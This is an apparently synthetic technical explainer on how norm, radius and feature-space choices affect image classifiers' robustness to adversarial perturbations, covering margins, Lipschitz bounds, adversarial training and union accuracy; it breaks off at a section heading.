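# How distance, kernel and feature-space choices affect a neural classifier's robustness to small perturbations

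## Perturbations, margins and the three places where distance enters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, though the model gets the original right. Research on such inputs in deep networks began in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently found that small changes could mislead support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

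The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007. On the scale used inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, that is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, according to the caption in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks and defences.

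Whether this change was small depends on the distance measure. No pixel's value changed by more than one step, but nearly every pixel changed, so the sum of the changes over the whole image is large.

### Four measures of a change

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour). Take 0 as black and 1 as white. A perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to those numbers, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Four are in common use:

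- L0 is the number of entries that changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was.)
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one entry.

Here are three perturbations of a four-pixel image, all of the same L2 size:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
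|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An attacker who may alter only one pixel can make only the change in the top row, while one limited to an L∞ distance of 0.3 can make only the change in the bottom row. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, with the caveat that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

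### Threat model, accuracy and margin

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input, usually every perturbation up to some size ε, the radius, in one chosen norm. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) defends this definition because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, but denies that it is a theory of which inputs look alike.

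Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change in the threat model, including no change at all. The two are equal at ε = 0. For any larger radius, nobody can test every allowed change, so attacks and certificates are used to bound robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound, because it may have missed a perturbation that works. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated radius changes the prediction on a given input, and the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified gives a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, the best known attack flips 30 of those 90, and certificates cover 45 of the 90. Its robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 60%. Certified mistakes do not count because, as Brau and colleagues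 point out, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. A correctly classified input is robust if its margin exceeds ε. The margin has a one-line formula for a linear classifier, but no one can compute it exactly for most networks.

### The margin of a linear classifier

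A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The score is w·x + b, and its sign decides the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so everything turns on how large w·δ can become for a δ of given size. The answer for size 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. A perturbation of size ε can then shift the score by at most ε‖w‖\*. To reach the boundary the attacker must shift it by |w·x + b|, and so

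margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

The dual norm follows from the attacker's best perturbation under each limit. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of L∞ is L1. Under an L1 limit, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual is L∞. L2 is its own dual, and the best perturbation points along w. In general, the dual of Lp is Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

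A classifier can appear robust when perturbations are measured in one norm but vulnerable when they are measured in another. For example, a grey image of 400 by 400 pixels has 160,000 inputs. If every weight is either +0.0025 or −0.0025, the L2 norm of w is exactly 1 and its L1 norm is 400. An input with a score of 1 then has an L2 margin of 1, which is ample against random noise. A random perturbation of L2 length 1 typically moves the score by only about 0.0025, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. However, the L∞ margin is 1/400, or 0.0025, which is less than one grey level of an 8-bit image (1/255, about 0.0039). An attacker can therefore flip the class by shifting every pixel a single grey level in the right direction. The two margins are consistent, because a perturbation of 0.0025 on each of 160,000 pixels has an L2 length of exactly 1.

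Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to this adding-up of many weak weights. They tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after they perturbed each pixel by 0.25. That change is visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people still read the digits easily. They expected the damage to grow in proportion to n, the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The usual way of initialising a network makes weights shrink as 1/√n, so the damage grows as √n. The example above follows the corrected rule, with √n = 400.

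### From linear classifiers to networks: the first-order rule

A deep network is not linear, but close to any one input a smooth function nearly is. The relevant function here is the loss, a number that training pushes down and that is high when the network's scores fit the true class badly. Its gradient g with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. For a small δ the loss changes by about g·δ, and the argument about dual norms carries over unchanged:

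largest rise in loss ≈ ε‖g‖\*

If the gradient at some image has an L1 norm of 40, an L∞ attacker with a radius of ε = 0.01 can raise the loss by about 0.4. The perturbation that does this is ε times the sign of each entry of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and used it to make a network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

The size of the gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's, is a first estimate of how vulnerable a network is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for most standard architectures, the L1 norm of the gradient at initialisation grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions, almost regardless of how the layers connect. In their experiments, the growth with image size persisted after training, though strong regularisation reduced and eventually removed it.

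It is less clear how far from the input the rule holds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines from images to their fast-gradient-sign counterparts through piecewise-linear networks. The two ends of each line lay on different linear pieces, and the lines crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. Both results can be true, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. The rule seems safe for comparing networks at a small radius, but it is a poor guide to the worst perturbation at a large one, and it cannot certify robustness at either.

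### Feature extractor and last layer

Splitting the network in two gives a bound that holds at every radius. All the layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns an input into a feature vector. The last layer turns that vector into a class, usually by taking its inner product with a weight vector w_i for each class i and choosing the class with the highest score. This kind of last layer is a linear classifier in feature space, so the margin there is easy to compute. In L2, the distance from the feature vector to the boundary between classes i and j is the gap between their scores divided by the length of w_i − w_j. The margin is the smallest of these distances when i is the predicted class and j is any other class.

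What the attacker changes, though, is the input. The link between the two spaces is the extractor's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The argument has two steps. If the feature-space margin is m, the feature vector has to travel at least m before the class can change. An input perturbation of size r moves the feature vector by at most L·r. The class therefore cannot change while L·r is below m, which gives

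input-space margin ≥ m / L

With a feature-space margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 50, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.02. If both distances are L2 but the attacker's limit is in L∞, the guaranteed radius is smaller still. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so an L2 radius of 0.02 is sure to contain only L∞ perturbations below about 0.0004, a tenth of a grey level.

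*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states the bound in this form and recommends holding L near 1 while training for a wide margin in feature space. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had already used the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify large networks with little computation. The relation can also be applied directly to the final scores. If L is the L2 Lipschitz constant of the whole map from input to scores, the certified L2 radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. The √2 appears because one score may fall while the other rises.

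A large score gap does not show that a classifier is robust unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56, a common convolutional network, had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but a perturbation of L2 length about 0.07 reduced that gap to zero. The other network was built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its certified radius was about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.34.

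The bound can also be very loose in the other direction. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so people multiply the layers' constants instead. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a product of about 58, even if the network moves no pair of inputs apart by close to that factor. A small m/L may therefore reflect a fragile network or just a crude estimate of L. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite constant over unrestricted inputs, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

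### Attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

Where certificates are weak or missing, robustness has to be tested with attacks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments, starting from a random point within the allowed radius. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss and makes a small change that raises the loss. If the step goes beyond the radius, PGD moves back to the nearest allowed point, which under an L∞ limit means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers only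 the networks they tested, and a failed PGD run does not prove that the network withstands the perturbations PGD did not try.

In adversarial training, the trainer first runs PGD on each batch of images to find perturbations that raise the loss as far as the threat model allows, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min–max problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the first-order rule to prove that, for a small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is approximately the same as adding a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖\* to the ordinary loss. The norm chosen for the attack therefore determines which norm of the gradient the training reduces. Because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, adversarial training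 comes with no certificate. The discussion of stable feature extractors covers how much robustness it provides.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not point towards the nearest adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find them. A defence can cause this by accident. For instance, if the last layer's outputs saturate, rounding can turn both the loss and its gradient into zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that mask gradients by design, including operations with no usable derivative and random transformations of the input. The first-order rule also fails under gradient masking, because a gradient near zero at the input suggests safety even though the loss may rise steeply a short distance away. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*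 (2024), gradient masking is one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks, and several tests now exist to detect it.

### Where distance enters

The bound guarantees a prediction when ε is smaller than m/L, and each of these three quantities depends on a choice of distance. The radius ε limits the attacker and has no meaning until someone picks a norm. The margin m depends on the last layer's decision rule, which may compare inner products, as above, or distances to a point that represents each class. The constant L depends on how far apart the extractor can move two nearby inputs in the feature space where that rule operates.

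## Choosing the norm and the radius

The norm and radius define the attacker a classifier has to withstand. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker may shift every value by up to 8/255, which makes a faint change over the whole picture. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out, shifting one value by 0.5, a hundred values by 0.05 each, or all 3,072 by 0.009 each. An L1 limit of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1, or shift 382 values by 8/255 each. An L0 limit suits an attacker who can tamper with a few pixels and does not mind if people notice.

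The usual radii for small colour images are 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255, or about 0.5, in L2, according to *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adversarial training. These conventions differ between datasets. For MNIST's handwritten digits, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used radii of 2 in L2, 10 in L1 and 0.3 in L∞, the last almost ten times the usual L∞ radius for small colour images.

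### Converting between norms

The set of all perturbations up to a given radius is called a ball, though in L∞ it is shaped like a cube. At a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, all 3,072 values have changed by the full amount. The L2 length of that change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is 3.5 times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Its L1 length is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96, which is eight times an L1 radius of 12. Even a point picked at random from the same L∞ ball typically has an L2 length of about 1.0, twice the usual radius.

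Conversely, an L∞ ball fits inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 only if its corners do, so its radius can be at most 0.5/√3,072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. For each limit, the table gives the radius of the largest ball in each of the other norms that fits inside it.

| A classifier robust to | is sure to be robust in L∞ up to | in L2 up to | in L1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
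| L2 of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 of 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

The numbers in the top row are small because an L2 or L1 attacker can put the whole perturbation on a single value, where the L∞ limit allows a change of only 0.031 (8/255). A proof of robustness at the usual L∞ radius therefore covers only a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius. The same arithmetic applies to certificates, which are covered in the discussion of stable feature extractors.

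A linear classifier's L∞ margin depends on the sum of its absolute weights, and its L1 margin depends on the largest absolute weight. For example, two weight vectors over 3,072 inputs can both have an L2 length of 1, one with a single nonzero weight of 1 and the other with 3,072 equal weights of about 0.018. They are equally vulnerable to L2 attacks, but the spread-out vector is 55 times as vulnerable to L∞ attacks and 1/55 as vulnerable to L1 attacks.

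### When two norms conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved a theorem about this contrast. Their example, taken from earlier work on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

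Suppose one attacker has an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.04, and another has an L1 budget of 2. A classifier that uses only x₀ is safe from the L∞ attacker, who cannot push x₀ from 1 to below 0. The L1 attacker can use its whole budget on x₀, changing it from y to −y and reducing robust accuracy to zero. If the classifier instead uses only the sum of the weak features, the L1 attacker can shift that sum, typically 200, by only 2. The L∞ attacker can move every weak feature by 0.04, which shifts the sum by 400. The sum's mean then goes from 200 to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

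Combining the features does not help. Suppose the L∞ attacker takes an input of class +1 and lowers all its weak features by 0.04. Its strong feature still equals +1 with probability 95%, but its weak features now follow the distribution of class −1. Now suppose the L1 attacker takes an input of class −1 and flips its strong feature. That feature now equals +1 with probability 95%, and the weak features still follow the distribution of class −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier that gets a share q of the first kind right can get at most 1 − q of the second kind right. The argument also works with the classes swapped, so the classifier's error rates against the two attackers must average at least 1/2, the same as if it always gave the same answer.

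Tramèr and Boneh extended the result to other pairs of dual norms, except L2 with itself. They also proved a slightly weaker version for L∞ perturbations paired with small rotations and shifts of the image. They point out that the distributions in these proofs are much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not prove that a classifier of photographs must make the same choice.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, approached the conflict through the shape of the decision boundary. One of their classes fills the surface of a sphere of radius r₁ and the other fills a larger sphere with the same centre and radius r₂. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes in L2 is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the corresponding L∞ boundary, they placed a cube on top of the inner sphere and let it grow until its upper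 corners touched the outer one. The centre of the cube is equally far from both classes in L∞, so it lies on that boundary. Its height above the inner sphere is

Δ = (−2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²))) / (d + 3)

where d is the number of inputs. With radii of 1 and 3, the halfway sphere is always at an L2 distance of 1 from each class. The L∞ boundary comes within 0.65 of the inner sphere when there are 10 inputs, 0.26 when there are 100, and 0.05 when there are 3,072. In general the gap shrinks as 1/√d.

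Schott and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations. Its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under L0 attacks, and they concluded that the defence had overfitted to L∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn. They added that one of Schott and colleagues' own models kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 8% under L∞ attacks.

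Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's spheres example shows only that a boundary can be good in L∞ and fragile in L2, although they present it as a provable trade-off. The halfway sphere has an L2 margin of 1 everywhere, so its L∞ margin is at least 1/√d, or 0.018 with 3,072 inputs. No boundary can have a larger minimum L∞ margin, because the two spheres are only 2/√d apart along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, and the boundary has to pass between them. The halfway sphere therefore has the best minimum margin in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh's example is stronger evidence of conflict, since it rules out any classifier that does well against both attackers.

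### Training against several norms at once

When several kinds of attack are expected, the relevant measure is union accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly under every threat model considered. Tramèr and Boneh tried two adversarial training strategies for this, both of which run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy trains on only the perturbed image with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. If three attacks raise the loss on an image to 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, "max" minimizes the loss of 2.0 and "avg" minimizes the mean of 1.1. The training compute for both strategies grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

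At each step, the attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) compares the steepest moves in the different norms and takes the one that raises the loss most, as Xie, He and Fang (2026) summarise it in *TaFD*, a paper on defending against different kinds of attack. A single perturbation can therefore mix steps from several norms. *RAMP* (2024), by Jiang and Singh, trains a network to give similar scores to an image under attacks in different norms, and uses gradient projection to combine conflicting training updates.

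Ordinary PGD is inefficient for L1 adversarial training because the steepest L1 step changes only one input value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh's version changes many of the values with the largest gradients at once, so training takes less compute.

Tramèr and Boneh tested the strategies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2,000/255, or 7.8. A network trained only against L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them, but its union accuracy was 16.4%. A network trained only against L1 attacks reached a union accuracy of 53.1%. It was much more robust to L∞ attacks than the geometry guarantees, since an L1 ball of radius 7.8 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 0.65/255. The "avg" strategy reached a union accuracy of 59.4% and "max" reached 61.1%, a difference about the size of the sampling error. The ceiling for union accuracy was 66.2%, the accuracy of the L1-trained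 network under L1 attacks alone.

On MNIST, training against L∞, L2 and L1 together gave a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The network's first layer had learned thresholds that filter out small pixel values. An L∞ attacker limited to 0.3 cannot raise a blank pixel above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, but PGD misses these attacks because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Training on PGD examples therefore reinforced gradient masking in those two norms. Gradient-free attacks revealed the masking.

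Union accuracy also leaves out attackers who mix methods. Against a linear classifier, dividing the attack between part of an L∞ budget and the remaining fraction of an L1 budget achieves no more than the stronger attack alone, because the resulting change in the score is a weighted average of the two full-strength changes. The CIFAR-10 network behaved in much the same way, with accuracy falling from 61.1% to 58.0% under the mixture. Mixing L∞ perturbations with rotations and translations did more harm, cutting accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

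### Union accuracy in 2026

Jin and colleagues compared several methods of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, testing robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One method, from Croce and colleagues (2022), relies on the geometry of the L1 and L∞ balls. Jin and colleagues also extended the training method RAMP with a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights.

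| Radii (L∞, L2, L1) | Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Croce and colleagues | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| | Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| | *RAMP* | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| | *RAMP* with the penalty of Jin and colleagues | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Croce and colleagues | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
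| | Tramèr and Boneh | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| | *RAMP* | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| | *RAMP* with the penalty of Jin and colleagues | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

The gains from the penalty are only 0.8 and 0.4 points. Jin and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, and the sampling error would be about half a point even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It is safer to conclude that the best methods in this comparison reach about 60% at the smaller radii and 37% at the larger ones, and that the two most recent are hard to rank.

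In every row, the union accuracy is almost equal to the accuracy in the weakest norm, which is L1 at the smaller radii and L2 at the larger ones. The choice of radii therefore decides which attack the union accuracy mostly reflects. The smaller set contains only two distinct threat models, because the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Its corners have an L2 length of only 0.43, so an image that withstands every perturbation in the L2 ball also withstands every one in the L∞ ball. In the larger set, the L∞ corners have an L2 length of 1.74, just beyond the L2 radius of 1.5, so each norm adds perturbations that the others don't include.

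### Norms between L1 and L2

The exponent p can take values other than 1, 2 and infinity. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine image classifiers and four datasets. For each combination, they set the radius so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They then measured how sparse the perturbations were, meaning how concentrated the change was in a few pixels, and how smooth they were, meaning how little they changed when blurred or differed between neighbouring pixels. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that maximised the lowest score. The best p was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It was near 1.3 for convolutional networks and somewhat higher and more variable for transformers.

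This result concerns the shape of attacks and is not a reason to defend in L1.4. Because the radius was adjusted until every attack did the same damage, the comparison cannot show which norm is most dangerous. Eilers and colleagues also did not ask people whether they found the perturbations harder to see. The method tends to favour an intermediate p, because smoothness generally increases and sparsity generally falls as p rises, and the method looks for the best compromise between the two on a common scale. They acknowledge that the dip in sparsity near p = 1 has another cause as well. They used one attack algorithm at exactly p = 1 and a different one above it, and for most models the first produced less sparse perturbations.

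They also trained networks on attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks with p close to 1 had to alter a large share of the image to fool these networks, and almost all of it for some transformers. This kind of adversarial training seems to be a particularly effective defence against sparse changes.

### Colour changes

A colour shift across a whole image can be large in every Lp norm and still look natural. Xie and colleagues give a first-order argument that robustness to such shifts conflicts with Lp robustness. Close to a given image, small colour adjustments span a set of directions V. A classifier ignores them, to first order, if the gradient of its loss has no component along V. But the classifier can tell the classes apart only if the gradient also has a certain component C along some task-relevant direction u.

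In L2, the shortest gradient that meets this requirement points along u and has length C/‖u‖. If the gradient must also be perpendicular to V, its length is at least C divided by the distance from u to V. If u makes an angle of 30 degrees with V, that distance is half the length of u, so the shortest allowed gradient is twice as long and an L2 attacker can raise the loss twice as much with the same small budget. When u is perpendicular to V, colour invariance does not lengthen the shortest gradient. The argument covers p strictly between 1 and infinity, so it leaves out L∞, and it applies to the shortest possible gradient, which may not be the one a trained network has.

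Their experiments show the same tension but are harder to interpret. They retrained several defences on a mixture of L∞, L2 and colour attacks, using CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. One defence, RAMP, kept 25.5% accuracy under an L∞ attack of radius 8/255 and 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE. Another, MNG, kept 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own network, which sorts each input by likely attack type and sends it to a matching set of filters, kept 13.6% and 37.4%.

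Xie and colleagues rank defences by average accuracy over seven attacks, and theirs leads with 31.9% against 25.6%. Its union accuracy can be no higher than 13.6%, its lowest accuracy under any single attack. The results for the retrained baselines are also erratic. RAMP scored 3.3% under the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset than CIFAR-100. Jin and colleagues report 43.4% for RAMP at the same radius, with a different network and training mixture. The colour attacks have no explicit size limit, so accuracy under them is not robust accuracy within a defined radius. Distances that follow human perception are one way to set such a limit.

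### Training over a range of radii

Even after the norm is fixed, it is uncertain which radius to train at. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at L∞ radii from 0 to 8/255 and tested each at every radius. They also built a single network that takes the radius as a second input. A small added module converts the radius into a scale and a shift for each feature channel, and they drew new radii throughout training. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

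| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fixed at 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| Fixed at 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Radius drawn at random, ordinary network | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |
| Added module, always set to 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 |
| Added module, set to the true radius | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |

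At each test radius, the network trained at that radius mostly did best. The ranking of two networks can therefore reverse as the test radius grows. The network trained at 2/255 beats the one trained at 8/255 at small test radii, but falls behind somewhere between 2/255 and 4/255.

Hou and Liu's main result is in the bottom row, where the tester gives the network the attack's strength. A real defender seldom knows this strength, and Hou and Liu leave estimating it to future work. The row above is the fair comparison because the module is always set to 8/255. In that setting, the network matches ordinary random-radius training on clean images and beats it by 6 points against attacks at 8/255.

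The advantage did not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At a radius of 8/255, a larger network with the module scored 21.8% even when given the true radius, while a network trained only at that radius scored 39.6%. Drawing the radius at random is a reasonable default when the attack strength is unknown, but the evidence for the extra module is mixed.

### Choosing and reporting a threat model

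The norm should match the attacker's access, if that is known. L0 or L1 suits an attacker who can edit a few pixels, and L∞ suits one who can add faint noise to the whole image. If the attacker's access is unknown, the evidence favours training and testing in several norms, since a network trained against L∞ alone may have almost no protection against L1. The radii should be chosen so that no ball lies inside another. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, an L2 ball adds a distinct test only if its radius is between 0.031 and 1.74.

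The task sets an upper limit on the radius. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. At much smaller radii, some perturbations already change how a person would label the image, and a classifier that keeps its original answer is then wrong. Choosing a large radius as a precaution also reduces clean accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, moving from the smaller set of radii to the larger one lowered the best method's clean accuracy from 87.1% to 74.9%.

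Since any single radius is partly arbitrary, a useful report gives accuracy at several radii, starting from zero, for each norm separately and for their union on the same test images. It should name the attacks behind each figure and note if the model receives the radius as an input. It should also state the size and scale of the images, because L1 and L2 radii are not comparable across image sizes. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the largest L∞ ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only 0.33/255, a seventh of the corresponding radius on CIFAR-10.

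## Measuring change by appearance or by class

An Lp norm measures how much pixel values change, which can differ from how much the picture appears to change. If a vertical line of twenty white pixels on a black background moves one pixel to the right, twenty pixels turn black and another twenty turn white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 change is √40, or about 6.3, and the L∞ change is the largest possible, but the picture still shows the same line. Blur and fog can also produce large Lp changes without hiding what an image shows.

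Conversely, an Lp ball can contain changes that put a different object in the picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of only 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within that distance of the goldfinch image will call the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller radius can exclude the pineapple, but then the classifier no longer has to be robust to the harmless noise.

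### Changes that alter the label for people

Tramèr and colleagues tested for this second error on MNIST. For each test digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find the closest match. Under an L0 limit, it copied selected clusters of differing pixels from the match. Under an L∞ limit, it moved every pixel towards the match by at most ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

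| Limit | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (26 of 784 pixels on average) | 55% | – |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Researchers who train networks to ignore small changes to MNIST images usually use an L∞ radius of 0.3, but some changes within that radius turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the successful images. An ordinary ResNet-18 matched people's new labels on 80% of the L0 images and 51% of the L∞ images at 0.4. Binary-ABS, a defence by Schott and colleagues, matched them on 47% and 8%, respectively. Its robust accuracy at 0.4, by the usual measure, was 60%.

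The ranking of individual models is uncertain. The figures at 0.3 are based on only about twenty images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report of the experiment, gave the undefended network 54% on the L0 images, slightly less than two of the defended networks. The trend across training radii is better evidence. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

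A robustness certificate can be correct and still guarantee the wrong label, because a change within the certified radius can make people see a different digit. One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under every L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at this radius, it kept the original label on 96 but agreed with people on only 63. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%.

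Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault, because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits and nothing like the altered ones, so a network can do well with crude cues. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in MNIST, even under noise of 0.4, but it would be of little use for handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training digits at random made the robust networks' labels match people's more often, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

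The usual radii for photographs are smaller, relative to the differences between classes, than those for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that L∞ noise of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Excessive robustness is therefore more of a concern on MNIST, or when someone chooses a large radius as a precaution.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance perfectly aligned with the task is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned in their sense if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example. This definition is stricter than robustness requires, since a threat model only needs small neighbourhoods that stay within one class. But checking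 those neighbourhoods requires knowing the true class boundaries, so any usable distance is an approximation.

### Distance between a network's activations

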